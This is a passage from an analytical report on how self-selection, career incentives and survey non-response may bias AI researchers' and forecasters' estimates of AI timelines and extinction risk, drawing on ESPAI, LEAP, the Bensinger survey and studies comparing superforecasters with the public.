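The sizes in the table are also rough. A bell curve fits dates badly because it puts about 5% of these students' estimates in the past and leaves out the long tail of late dates found in real estimates. Nobody appears to have measured ρ for AI research, so the formula can show that a shift of several years is plausible, but not how large the actual shift is.

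### AI Impacts' estimate of "roughly decades"

AI Impacts, the group that runs ESPAI, has tried to measure this selection effect by comparing different groups' predictions. Its *Selection bias from optimistic experts* argues that people who are optimistic about progress in AI are more likely to enter the field, and that those who are optimistic about human-level machines are then more likely to specialise in artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad, human-like abilities. If so, AGI researchers should give the earliest dates for human-level AI, other AI researchers later ones, and outsiders the latest.

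AGI researchers have tended to predict human-level AI sooner than other AI researchers, who have tended to predict it sooner than people outside the field. AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* uses a collection of public predictions that came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on risks from AI. AI Impacts converted each statement into the first year by which the person seemed to think human-level AI was more likely than not. For predictions made since 2000, the median was 2033 among AGI researchers, 2051 among other AI researchers and 2101 among people outside the field. Futurists, who write about the long-run future for a living or as a cause, had a median of 2031.

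AI Impacts concludes from these gaps that published predictions are probably too early "by roughly decades", because most of them come from AI researchers and a large share of those from AGI specialists. It notes that self-selection biases the overall forecast when the optimistic groups make most of the predictions, but not when every group is represented in proportion to its size. Of the surveys it had recorded, 80% were aimed at AI or AGI researchers.

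This evidence is old and sparse. The comparison describes opinion as of 2015, on a page last updated in November 2020, and the page that draws the conclusion is undated. The comparison uses 13 statements from AGI researchers, 16 from other AI researchers, 6 from futurists and 6 from everyone else, so the 2101 median depends on six people who chose to make a public prediction. The statements span at least 12 years, so some of the differences between groups may reflect when people made their predictions. A separate survey by the Future of Humanity Institute, then a research centre at Oxford, found little difference between computer scientists and other academics, though AI Impacts did not look into it closely.

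Under the selection formula, if a tenth of AI researchers specialise in AGI and estimates have a 20-year spread, a correlation of about 0.46 would produce the 18-year gap between AGI specialists and other AI researchers. That correlation is strong but possible. The 50-year gap between AI researchers and outsiders would need a correlation of about 0.93, even if only 1% of people became AI researchers. Self-selection therefore can't explain the whole 50-year gap unless outsiders' estimates have a spread far wider than 20 years.

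AI Impacts accepts that expertise might explain the differences between groups, and treats those differences as the most that self-selection could account for. But the effect of self-selection could be larger if learning about AI made people more aware of the difficulties, because expertise would then push researchers' forecasts later and hide part of that effect.

Later forecasts also make the outsiders a poor neutral baseline. In one year, ESPAI's 50% date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier, towards the dates the AGI specialists had given years before. This makes it harder to attribute the whole gap between the specialists' forecasts and everyone else's to bias, though it doesn't prove the specialists right.

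### Does studying AI change people's minds?

The main alternative to self-selection is that researchers expect AI sooner because they have studied it. Someone who begins a doctorate with no opinion might see several years of results and decide that progress is faster than most people realise. If this explanation is right, researchers' average forecast changes for good reasons after they enter the field, and discounting it would throw away what they have learned.

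The same puzzle arises in philosophy of religion, where the data are better. The PhilPapers surveys collect academic philosophers' views on questions such as whether God exists. In the first survey, which had 931 respondents, 72.3% of specialists in philosophy of religion were theists, compared with 11.6% of other philosophers. In the 2020 survey, the figures were 78% and 17%. Either most people who study the arguments for God closely come to accept them, or believers are much more likely to take up the subject.

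De Cruz (2018), in *Religious beliefs and philosophical views*, asked 139 philosophers of religion how their beliefs had changed. Seventeen had moved from belief to non-belief, often as undergraduates who had just encountered the objections to theism, and 13 had moved the other way. At the time of the survey, 85 respondents were theists, 11 of whom had once been non-believers, and 33 were atheists or agnostics, 12 of whom had once been believers. Without those changes, there would have been 86 believers instead of 85, so the specialists were about as religious before they changed their minds as after.

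Philosophers of religion's reasons for choosing the field fit this too. About 44% mentioned a religious upbringing, identity or experience. Study changed some people's beliefs, but the changes went both ways and nearly cancelled out, so the majority more likely comes from who enters the field. De Cruz recruited through a mailing list and blogs and relied on people's memories of their own beliefs, so the result is suggestive. It also can't show that AI works the same way, since AI researchers, unlike philosophers of religion, see new experimental results every month.

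A commenter on *four mindset disagreements behind existential risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that citing the views of OpenAI and DeepMind staff who work on long-term AI is like citing philosophers of religion to show that most philosophers are theists. The comparison is a fair warning about who is in the sample, but it doesn't show that the specialists in either field are wrong.

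The simplest way to separate the effects of self-selection and employment incentives on AI researchers' forecasts would be to collect forecasts from people before they enter the field. If students who later join a lab already expected AI to arrive ten years sooner than their classmates did, the job did not produce the difference.

Surveying the same people repeatedly would show when their opinions change. Under pure self-selection, new recruits should already forecast early dates when they join a lab, and their forecasts should then change in line with everyone else's. If evidence persuades them, they should forecast typical dates when they join and earlier ones later, and outsiders who see the same evidence should shift too. If the job itself biases them, their forecasts should become earlier while those of equally well-informed outsiders stay the same. LEAP has the right design but includes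 very few lab staff, and few of its experts are likely to change jobs in any one year. A useful panel would also have to keep surveying people after they leave a lab, because otherwise departures could look like changes of opinion.

The cleanest test would use random assignment, as the debating experiments did. A fellowship with more qualified applicants than places could fill its last places by lottery and ask everyone in the lottery for timeline and risk estimates a year later. Any lasting difference between winners and losers would have to come from working in the field. The test would still not show whether the winners had learnt something true or picked up their colleagues' assumptions.

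### Risk estimates differ between organisations

Within AI safety, people sort themselves again when they choose an employer. In May 2021 Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term risks from AI, and 44 replied. He invited staff at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind, two university research centres and the funder Open Philanthropy, as well as people who had recently left OpenAI. In one question, he asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended.

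| Employer | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 80% | 70% |
| OpenAI | 21% | 26% |
| None given | 45% | 35% |
| Any named employer except MIRI | 28% | 26% |
| All respondents | 40% | 30% |

Only 27 people named an employer and only 5 of those were at MIRI, so the exact figures mean little. But all of these people worked on the same subject, and MIRI's median was more than twice OpenAI's. MIRI's founders had argued for years that advanced AI would probably be disastrous, which very likely affected who applied. Money could also explain part of the gap, since OpenAI, unlike MIRI, sells AI.

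OpenAI employed people who thought the technology might well go badly wrong. The median answer from OpenAI respondents to Bensinger's survey was 26%, far above the 5% that published AI researchers gave in ESPAI, although Bensinger's question covered more than extinction and disempowerment. These respondents were not typical of OpenAI's staff, because Bensinger had asked for people who researched long-term AI topics. A survey of the company's engineers might have given a very different number.

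Another survey of AI safety and governance researchers, from around the same time, found a median estimate of 10% for the probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI. It covered a broader set of causes than Bensinger's survey, so its figure should if anything have been higher. One of its 43 respondents who gave an affiliation worked at MIRI, compared with 5 of 27 in Bensinger's. MIRI's share can't fully explain the difference, since respondents from the other named employers in Bensinger's survey still averaged 28%. The two surveys also approached different organisations, and the 10% survey offered fourteen answer options below 10% and only two above 90%, which may have made low answers seem more normal.

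A survey from February 2026 shows the effect of choosing a narrow group most clearly. The organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in work on catastrophic risks, questioned attendees beforehand and published the answers of 59 who agreed. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%. Their median date for a 50% chance of AGI was 2033, with AGI defined as AI that could do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people.

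These figures look extreme beside ESPAI's 5% and 2047. Some of the difference arises because AI advanced a great deal between late 2023 and early 2026, and some because ESPAI asked about every task rather than 90% of jobs. Much of the rest probably comes from who attends such a meeting. The organisers warn that the sample probably leans towards people who already thought these risks deserved attention. Commenters on the results added that people who expect AGI to be far away have less reason to become safety leaders, and that researchers who worry mainly about present-day harms tend to call themselves AI ethicists and would be unlikely to attend.

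The attendees also agreed closely about dates, with half of them putting the 50% date between 2031 and 2036. Strong sorting can produce such agreement even when nobody learns anything. In the first example above, where belief alone decided who entered, the standard deviation fell from 20 years to about 10. The 59 attendees were invited partly because they share an outlook, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had reached that outlook separately.

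### Opposing flows into the labs

Self-selection mostly makes the average forecast for human-level AI among frontier lab staff earlier. People who expect it soon have more reason to join, and staff who lose faith in rapid progress may leave.

Fear of AI keeps some people out of the labs and brings others into their safety teams, so the selection pressures conflict for risk. The route into the safety teams is well established, and one respondent to the 2026 survey wrote that most AI safety fellowships act as internship programmes for the labs. If the two effects were equal, ρ for risk would be near zero and the lab's average would match the outsiders', even though almost nobody had joined at random.

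A lab that attracts people who expect AI early may also attract people who give high risk estimates. Among the 2026 respondents, those with earlier dates tended to give higher risks, with a correlation of magnitude 0.25. Suppose a lab's recruits expect AI 16 years earlier than average, as in the table's 1% row, which is 0.8 standard deviations. If risk had no other influence on who joined, their risk estimates would be higher by 0.25 × 0.8, or 0.2 standard deviations. That would be about 5 percentage points, since the 2026 estimates had a standard deviation of 24 points. A lab could therefore end up with unusually worried staff without trying to hire them, although the correlation is weak, comes from safety leaders, and might be different among engineers.

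Resignations then change the average again. Imagine a lab with 100 researchers, of whom 80 put the risk at 5% and 20 put it at 40%, for a mean of 12%. If 10 of the more worried researchers resign, as Jacob Coxon did, the mean falls to about 9%. Anyone who surveyed the lab before and after would see average concern decline, even though nobody had become less concerned. The median would be 5% both times, so it would not reflect the departures at all.

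It is reasonable to expect self-selection to make lab staff's timeline estimates too early, unless staff differ from outsiders because they know more. There is no similar reason to adjust their risk estimates in either direction until someone measures which flow of people is larger.

### Who moves to industry, and for how much

*Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) linked the publications of 42,000 AI researchers in the United States to employment records from 2001 to 2021. The share working in industry (anywhere outside universities) rose from 48% in 2001 to 68% in 2019.

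The researchers who leave universities are mostly young. In 2021, 6.6% of academic AI researchers under 40 moved to industry, compared with 3.4% of those of all ages. The rate for those under 40 had been about 4.4% in 2010. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. After that, young researchers increasingly moved to large companies at least 20 years old, while moves to smaller or younger firms stayed flat. About 70% of those who left academia were still in industry five years later.

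To estimate how much leaving academia raises earnings, Akcigit and colleagues compared researchers who went to industry with similar researchers who moved between universities. Both groups were willing to change jobs, which removes one difference between leavers and stayers. Earnings rose 63% more for those who went to industry. Among scientists in general, the same comparison gave 23%.

The pay gap between industry and universities is much wider among top earners. The best-paid 1% of AI researchers in industry earned about $595,000 a year in 2001 and $1.94 million in 2021, after adjusting for inflation. Pay for the top 1% in universities rose from $301,000 to $392,000. The industry figures leave out unexercised share options and later gains on shares, so they understate how much some researchers stood to gain from their employer's success.

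Pay on this scale probably attracts people who would join whatever they thought about timelines, which lowers ρ and weakens self-selection. But it probably also gives everyone who joins a larger stake in the technology, and so a stronger motive to believe in it. A lab that raised salaries sharply might therefore hire people whose views were more ordinary at first but changed more after they joined.

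Employment incentives and self-selection affect academics too. The share with a second job rose from 9.9% in 2001–2016 to 11.5% in 2017–2021, and the share of their earnings from second jobs in industry rose from 6.3% to 7.6%. Both figures miss most consulting, which doesn't appear in the employment records. Self-selection may affect academics even more than industry researchers, because academics are now the smaller group, with 68% of the profession in industry. For example, people who expect AI early may be more inclined to move to industry. If that correlation is 0.3 and forecasts have a standard deviation of 20 years, industry researchers' average forecast would be about 3 years earlier than the whole profession's, and academics' would be nearly 7 years later. A reader who treats professors as the neutral standard would then attribute the whole 10-year gap to industry, although most of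 it would come from which researchers stayed in academia.

These records contain no information about beliefs, so the correlation of 0.3 is still an assumption. They also contain little information about frontier labs, because "industry" includes banks and hospitals, OpenAI and Anthropic were too young to count among the large established companies, and the data end before ChatGPT and the hiring race that followed.

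In the same records, researchers who had moved to industry three years earlier were 30 percentage points less likely to publish a paper in a given year than those who had moved between universities. People who join a lab and stop publishing drop off ESPAI's invitation list, so the survey can easily miss lab staff.

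## Who answers the surveys

Most AI researchers invited to take a survey don't respond, so non-response can bias the results even when the invitation list is perfect. The best measurements of this bias come from ESPAI.

### How ESPAI found its respondents

For the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues collected about 21,800 names from work published at the six venues in 2022 and found email addresses for 20,066 of them. About 8% of the emails bounced, leaving 18,459 working addresses. People at 2,778 of these addresses (15%) answered.

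The team sent an advance notice, an invitation and at least four reminders. It offered $50, or an equivalent donation to charity, for a questionnaire that took about 16 minutes. It had first tested payment on two small groups, and the group offered money responded at a substantially higher rate. Payment should also reduce bias, because it gives researchers with no interest in the future of AI a reason to take part.

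The invitation did not mention risk, but it named some of the researchers and their institutions and linked to earlier rounds of the survey, so a curious recipient could have guessed that the survey would include questions about catastrophe.

### What the checks found

About 95% of people who answered any question reached the end of the survey, and on average 96% of those who saw a question answered it. AI Impacts considered a pessimistic case in which the least concerned 5% of people left early and the least concerned 5% of the rest skipped the extinction question. The true median would then be the answer now at the 45th percentile, which is 5%, the same as the reported median.

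Another 492 people opened the survey and answered nothing. They could see at most three pages, and only the third mentioned extinction, so AI Impacts thinks they could not have caused much bias. But a fairly small group of missing sceptics could change the headline median. On the question about the long-run effects of HLMI, 57.8% of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. If all 492 would have given less than 5%, that share would drop to about 49% and the median would fall just below 5%, though it is unlikely that all of them thought alike.

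Grace and colleagues also looked up public information about random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. Employer made the largest difference.

| Group | How often they responded | How their answers differed |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers in industry | 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents | Same 5% median for risk as academics |
| Women | 66% as common among respondents as among non-respondents | Expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad |
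| Authors with 1,000 or more citations | 69% of the overall response rate | 59% gave extremely bad outcomes at least 5%, against 57.8% of everyone |
| People who did undergraduate study in Asia | 84% of the overall response rate | Expected HLMI 11 years earlier, with a 10% median for extinction or disempowerment |

The figure for industry implies that about 10% of industry researchers answered, compared with 15% overall. Fifty dollars may matter less to people on industry salaries. Academics and industry researchers gave the same median risk estimate, so weighting industry researchers by their proper share would barely change the overall median. But "industry" covers every kind of company, so this doesn't show that staff at frontier labs agree with academics.

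Correcting for the shortage of Asian-educated researchers would also change little. They made up about 39% of the researchers whose HLMI forecasts Grace and colleagues compared by region. Since they responded at 84% of the normal rate, their true share would be about 46%. If seven more people in every hundred expected HLMI 11 years sooner, the average date would be less than a year earlier. The correction would also raise the survey's risk estimates slightly. Both changes are the opposite of what most critics of the survey suspect. Women were only about one in ten of either sample, so the shortage of women can't have changed the totals much.

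All of these comparisons use facts that anyone can find on a researcher's web page, such as age, sex and citation count. Two professors who match on these can disagree completely about extinction, so the comparisons cannot show whether worried researchers were more likely to reply.

A question about how much respondents had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines comes closer to measuring opinion. Only 10.3% chose "a great deal". Among those who had thought about it "a little" or "very little", the median risk estimate was still 5%, and AI Impacts argues that such people are unlikely to have taken part out of concern about AI. Even if everyone in the 10.3% was a committed campaigner who gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, 53% of the remaining respondents would still be at 5% or above.

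Enthusiasts therefore did not create the 5% median, but it could still be too high because sceptics did not respond. A researcher who finds the subject silly and deletes the survey invitation is missing from every subgroup of respondents, including those who have hardly thought about the subject.

### Objections to the survey and AI Impacts' replies

Scientific American pointed to AI Impacts' links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and increasingly treats AI as a threat to human existence. Researchers who sympathise with the movement might answer the survey because they recognise the names on the invitation, while those who dislike it might decline for the same reason.

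AI Impacts replies that it varied the logos and affiliations on its 2022 invitations, using Oxford, MIRI, its own name or nothing, and saw no systematic effect on response rates, though it admits that this was not a careful experiment. Equal response rates would also be weak evidence, because a logo could attract sympathisers and repel critics in equal numbers, which would change who answers but not how many. A better reply is that the 2016 survey produced the same 5% median when hardly anyone had heard of AI Impacts.

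The money came from Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, both of which support work on catastrophic risks from AI. AI Impacts says that such money is easy to find and that much of it went to respondents. The group argues that it would be odd to spend about $100,000 on reducing non-response bias if the aim were to please funders who wanted a biased result. This is convincing about the answers, since respondents were paid the same whatever they said, and Grace and colleagues registered their analysis plan in advance and released the anonymised data. The argument is weaker for the choice of topics, because a sponsor can influence a study, as in drug trials, by favouring people who already want to ask certain questions, even if nobody adjusts a result.

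Critics also call the questions loaded. AI Impacts answers that half of the respondents rated everyday risks such as misinformation before the survey mentioned extinction. That order makes people less likely to quit in disgust, but it doesn't show that the 5% reflects an opinion they already held. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which members of the public gave estimates of AI risk nearly a million times apart, depending on how the researchers asked. The estimates were far lower when people first saw the odds of other rare events. AI Impacts responds that someone who believed the risk was one in a million would type 0 or 1, not 5. That is reasonable, though many respondents may have had no estimate until the survey asked for one.

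Researchers give a different impression when asked an open question. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports 3,718 answers to "What worries you most about AI?" Nearly a quarter mentioned misuse or careless use, and only a small fraction mentioned existential threats. This is compatible with ESPAI's results, which are evidence of the probabilities researchers give when asked but poor evidence of what worries them most. A person can put extinction at 5% and still worry more about fraud next year.

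The hardest objection to answer is that some researchers refuse the surveys on principle. In 2024 AI Impacts gave non-respondents a link where they could explain why they hadn't taken part, and 12 people used it. Two wanted to avoid consequences they expected from this kind of research, such as support for slowing AI or attention to long-term risks at the expense of present ones. AI Impacts takes this as a hint that perhaps 10% of non-respondents refuse because of their opinions, but thinks even that much is unlikely and says the effect would be small.

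If 10% of non-respondents were sceptics who would all have answered below 5%, and everyone else resembled the respondents, the share giving at least 5% would fall from 58% to 53%, and the median would still be at least 5%. The median would drop below 5% if such sceptics made up more than about 16% of non-respondents, and two out of 12 is 17%. Twelve replies from people who chose to explain themselves aren't enough to distinguish 10% from 16%, so AI Impacts may be right, but its poll doesn't establish it.

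### How far non-response could move the results

The effect of an 85% non-response rate can't be usefully bounded without assumptions about the people who didn't answer. Suppose 40% of respondents give catastrophe at least a 10% chance. (The actual figure was between 38% and 51%, depending on the question.) Those respondents are 6% of everyone invited. The survey data alone are therefore consistent with a true share anywhere from 6%, if no non-respondent agreed with them, to 91%, if every non-respondent did.

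A more useful approach is to assume that concerned researchers are *k* times as likely to answer as unconcerned ones. The correction is then

true odds = observed odds / *k*

where the odds are the share who are concerned divided by the share who are not.

For example, if 250 of 1,000 researchers are concerned, and 24% of them reply compared with 12% of the others, *k* is 2 and the survey receives 60 concerned answers and 90 unconcerned ones. The response rate is 15%, as in ESPAI, and 40% of respondents are concerned although only 25% of researchers are. The formula corrects this by dividing the observed odds of 40 to 60, or 0.67, by 2, which gives odds of 0.33, or a share of 25%.

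The table applies the formula to two definitions of concern. The same *k* need not hold for both.

| *k* | True share giving at least 10%, if 40% of respondents do | True share giving at least 5%, if 57.8% of respondents do |
|---|---|---|
| 0.67 | 50% | 67% |
| 1 | 40% | 58% |
| 1.2 | 36% | 53% |
| 1.37 | 33% | 50% |
| 1.5 | 31% | 48% |
| 2 | 25% | 41% |
| 3 | 18% | 31% |

The median risk estimate falls below 5% once *k* exceeds about 1.37, which requires only a small difference in response rates. With an overall response rate of 15%, it would happen if slightly more than 17% of concerned researchers and slightly less than 13% of the rest answered. The published shares don't show how the lower answers are distributed, so we can't calculate how far below 5% the median would fall.

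Nobody has measured *k* for opinions about AI risk, but the demographic checks suggest a plausible range. The overall response rate was about 1.5 times the rate among industry researchers. When the invitation doesn't mention risk, people's views about extinction should affect whether they answer less than their jobs do, so a *k* of 2 or 3 seems too high. Values between 1 and 1.5 seem more plausible. *k* could also be slightly below 1, because Asian-educated researchers were under-represented and were more worried than average.

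The exact median of 5% therefore depends heavily on who responded, but the finding that many researchers see a serious risk depends on it much less. Even if concerned researchers were twice as likely to respond, a quarter of the profession would still put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more.

### Samples with weaker controls

The formula doesn't include the response rate, so a survey answered by 4% of the people invited would need the same correction as one answered by 15%, if *k* were the same in both. A low response rate still matters because it allows a larger *k*, and because the few who answer are more likely to be unusual.

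The survey by O'Donovan and colleagues had 4,260 respondents in the summer of 2024, according to Tech Brew (2025), about 50% more than ESPAI 2023. The larger sample reduces random error but doesn't correct for bias in who chose to reply. AI Impacts puts the survey's response rate at 4% and says that it chose its population less transparently, apparently excluded 20% of completed questionnaires and reported no attempt to measure non-response bias. AI Impacts runs ESPAI, a rival survey, but its criticisms are specific enough to check.

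An older survey shows how much unequal response rates can skew a combined sample. In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom (2016, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*) polled four groups about machines able to do most human professions as well as a typical person. Response rates ranged from 10% among members of a Greek AI association to 65% among people who had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence in Oxford. The conference-goers knew the organisers and were committed to the idea of general AI. They were about 20% of the people invited but supplied 42% of the answers.

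They were also the most worried. On average they gave a 24% chance that the long-run impact would be "extremely bad", compared with 6% for the Greek association and 8% for a group of highly cited AI researchers. The published average for all respondents was 18%, but weighting each group by the number of people invited instead of the number who answered reduces it to about 12%. About a third of the published average therefore came from differences in response rates among the four groups. This adjustment doesn't account for differences within each group between those who answered and those who didn't.

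The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of AI, did not respond to Müller and Bostrom's survey, writing, "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire." To find out what non-respondents thought, Müller and Bostrom picked 28 at random from two of the groups and pressed them by personal email. Three answered. The two from the highly cited group expected human-level machines sooner than their colleagues had, and the third gave a date later than his or her group's median but earlier than its mean.

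Müller and Bostrom found no evidence that non-respondents expect later dates, and rightly added that the sample was too small for confidence. People who give in to a personal request may also resemble the original respondents more than the 25 who still refused. The method is still good, and a larger version could measure *k* directly. AI Impacts says it could pay some people much more than $50 and estimate the effect. If the extra respondents gave lower risk estimates, the difference would show roughly how much the usual sample overstates concern.

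Some recent surveys recruit people through their interest in the subject. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, acknowledges that experts who nominate themselves for such surveys may be more concerned than experts in general.

An event at Harvard in March 2026 is a more extreme case. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience at a talk about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book Soares co-wrote. About 180 people attended, and 89 completed questionnaires before and after. Before the talk, their median estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment was in the 40–60% band. The question resembled ESPAI's but included the assumption that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, which probably raised the answers.

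About half of that audience completed both questionnaires, more than three times ESPAI's response rate, but the result is much weaker evidence about AI researchers. A high response rate protects against bias only when the people invited were a fair sample. Just eight of the 89 were faculty or academic researchers, and everyone had chosen to attend an evening event about a book with that title. Kestin and Soares acknowledge the self-selection.

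### Lab staff who never receive an invitation

ESPAI's list leaves out lab staff who don't publish, so the 15% response rate doesn't include them as non-respondents.

Suppose a frontier lab employs 1,000 researchers and 300 of them published at one of those venues. If they answered at the 10% rate typical of industry, 30 would respond, making up about 1% of the survey's sample. Those 30 might also differ from their colleagues, since the work that most affects researchers' views on timelines may not be work their company lets them publish. Giving the 30 answers more weight would correct for the low response among the 300, but not for the absence of the 700 who had no chance to answer.

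## How far lab staff, academics, forecasters and the public differ

If employment distorts forecasts, people with different employers should give different forecasts. Several surveys allow this comparison, but few include enough lab staff to support strong conclusions about the labs.

A gap between two groups' forecasts can have several causes. Suppose lab staff expect human-level AI in 2034 and academics expect it in 2042. Incentives at the labs might account for all eight years, or lab staff might know more. Incentives might also have made the lab date five years too early while a wish to seem cautious made the academic date three years too late. Agreement between the groups doesn't rule out bias either, because comparing them can reveal only the biases they don't share. If everyone who enters AI research expects human-level AI five years too early, lab staff and academics can give the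 same date and both be wrong by five years.

### LEAP's four groups of experts

LEAP allows the broadest comparison of numerical forecasts. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, which covers the first three surveys, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found no systematic differences between the panel's computer scientists, industry professionals, economists and policy specialists. The Forecasting Research Institute compared every pair of groups on questions about AI progress and found statistically significant differences in 32 of 408 comparisons (7.8%), when chance alone would produce about 20. The excess may mean little, because the same people answered every question and one unusual group would affect many comparisons. The institute concluded that the results cast doubt on the popular belief that AI companies' employees expect faster progress than others do.

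That conclusion is reasonable for the industry as a whole but weak for frontier labs. Only 20 of the 76 industry members worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, and Nvidia is mainly a chip company. The headline comparison averages these 20 with the rest of industry. If they expected AI eight years sooner than the other groups did, and the remaining 56 matched those groups, the industry average would be only about two years earlier.

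The table gives the smallest real difference that a single question would have an 80% chance of detecting, if forecast dates have a standard deviation of 20 years and the significance threshold is the usual 5%.

| Groups compared | Difference needed |
|---|---|
| 76 industry members and 76 computer scientists, if everyone in industry differs | 9 years |
| The same two groups, if only the 20 people at leading companies differ | 35 years among those 20 |
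| The 20 people at leading companies and the other 319 experts | 13 years |

The cautious estimate of bias from the debating experiments was a quarter of a standard deviation, which would be 5 years here. Even if all 76 industry members had a bias of that size, the chance of detecting it with one LEAP question would be only about a third. A consistent bias could still show up over dozens of questions, so LEAP is decent evidence against a large gap between industry and the other groups, but it can't rule out a bias of several years among lab staff.

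Murphy and colleagues identified industry members by their work on frontier models or their jobs at well-funded AI companies, so many of the other 56 probably also stand to gain if AI succeeds. That makes the result slightly more informative about the effect of pay, since people with a commercial stake in AI gave much the same forecasts as economists and policy specialists.

Industry staff were also the least likely to take part. Of the 1,640 people on LEAP's full industry list, 57 (3%) completed at least one survey, compared with 8% of the computer scientists and 11% of the policy specialists. (These figures classify people by how LEAP found them, so the industry count is lower than 76.) LEAP drew random samples from some of its longer lists, so the true response rates may be higher. Murphy and colleagues reweighted the answers to match the people they had set out to reach, and the main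 conclusions did not change. Reweighting cannot correct the results if the lab employees who join a forecasting panel think differently from those who ignore the invitation.

Unlike ESPAI, LEAP ties part of participants' pay to the accuracy of their forecasts. This discourages misreporting on questions with near-term answers, though it may do little about bias in forecasts that participants sincerely believe.

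### A forecast of votes reported as a probability

The well-known LEAP figure of 23% for "rapid" AI progress by 2030 is the share of votes that the average expert predicted for that scenario. The question asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would, in 2030, choose each of three scenarios as the closest match to reality. Murphy and colleagues initially reported the figure as the chance that the average expert gave to rapid progress.

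The share of a panel expected to call progress rapid can be very different from the probability that progress will be rapid. Someone who is almost certain that progress will be moderate might still expect 23% of the panel to call it rapid, just as an election forecaster can expect a candidate to win 45% of the vote but give that candidate almost no chance of winning. Readers pointed out the error, and the institute corrected its wording in November 2025.

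The corrected figure can still be used to compare groups, since everyone answered the same question. But asking people to predict a vote may hide differences in their beliefs. A lab researcher who feels sure that progress will be rapid must still allow for colleagues who will judge the same events differently, and so will give a number well below 100%.

### A wider gap in interviews

Interviews suggest that lab staff and academics disagree about how AI will advance. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 people in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), asking whether AI could take over AI research. Seven worked at frontier labs, four had left one, nine were academics, and five worked at other companies or non-profits. Lab staff mostly saw a clear path through steady improvement, while academics more often expected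 obstacles that would require new ideas. Former lab staff had mixed views.

Participants disagreed about what caused the gap. One former lab researcher attributed it to experience, because people inside the labs had repeatedly seen arguments against rapid progress turn out to be false. Some lab staff mentioned selection, saying that "deep believers" tend to leave universities for the labs. More sceptical participants pointed out that labs answer to investors and so have a reason to exaggerate.

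Academics described pressure in the opposite direction. A professor said people in universities take a lack of criticism as a sign of ignorance, and a doctoral student said anyone who raises the idea of an intelligence explosion risks being ridiculed as "a bit of a crackpot". This pressure is another reason not to treat academics as a neutral baseline.

The sample is too small and selective to measure the gap. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, of whom 25 took part. They found 10 of the 25 through personal networks, including contacts from a training programme for AI safety researchers. They found another seven by searching for papers on subjects such as recursive self-improvement, so the academics they interviewed had probably thought about these subjects more than most professors. They also used an AI model, Claude, to classify the participants' positions from the transcripts.

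A larger survey fits their account of academic opinion. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a poll of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. The poll doesn't show how lab staff would have answered, although their employers have spent a great deal of money on the assumption that scaling is likely to produce it.

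The interview and LEAP results can both be right, because LEAP's questions are mostly about measurable outcomes, such as the share of working hours that AI will assist. Two people can give similar forecasts of that share even if they disagree about whether AI will soon do research on its own.

### Superforecasters and the public

Most superforecasters have no career in AI to protect, so if a stake in AI made experts' timelines much too early, superforecasters should give later ones. In 2025 they expected slightly less progress than LEAP's experts, but by spring 2026 they expected some milestones sooner.

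The table combines results from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which covers a survey in April and May, and *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), which covers one in May and June. Figures are medians except in the last two rows.

| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year by which AI has a 50% chance of completing eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
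| Longest software task AI will complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
| Year of AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2050 | 2047 | not reported |
| Chance by 2050 of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage | 62% | 70% | 35% |
| Share expecting AI to have a positive effect on the US over 20 years | 57.5% | 69.8% | 42.0% |
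| Average rating of AI's impact by 2040, in 2025 and then in 2026 | 7.86, then 8.06 | 7.50, then 7.89 | 7.18, then 7.25 |

The last row uses a scale on which electricity scores 8 and agriculture 9. It is the best evidence of how opinions changed, because it covers the same people, including 264 experts and superforecasters, over about nine months. The gap between experts and superforecasters fell from 0.36 points to 0.17, mostly because superforecasters moved towards the experts. The gap between experts and the public grew from 0.68 to 0.81.

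The narrowing gap suggests that bias among the experts did not explain all of the original difference, since new evidence seems to have persuaded people with less at stake. But the superforecasters may partly have deferred to the experts, because they follow the same news as everyone else and the Forecasting Research Institute publishes each round of LEAP results. The convergence is also almost no evidence about lab staff, because so few of the experts worked at the leading companies.

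The public's later dates are even weaker evidence that experts are biased. The public has no stake in an early date, but most people also know less about current systems. In the 2025 surveys, Murphy and colleagues found that the median member of the public expected AI to assist 10% of US working hours by 2030, compared with 18% among experts. Adjusting the experts' forecasts to match the public's would remove the effect of the experts' extra knowledge along with any bias.

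Superforecasters were the most likely to expect both a serious AI accident and a positive overall effect. These expectations are compatible, since a technology can cause a disaster that kills 50 people and still do far more good than harm. A group's optimism about AI's benefits is therefore a poor guide to its estimates of AI's dangers.

### Why LEAP's 2050 and ESPAI's 2047 are different forecasts

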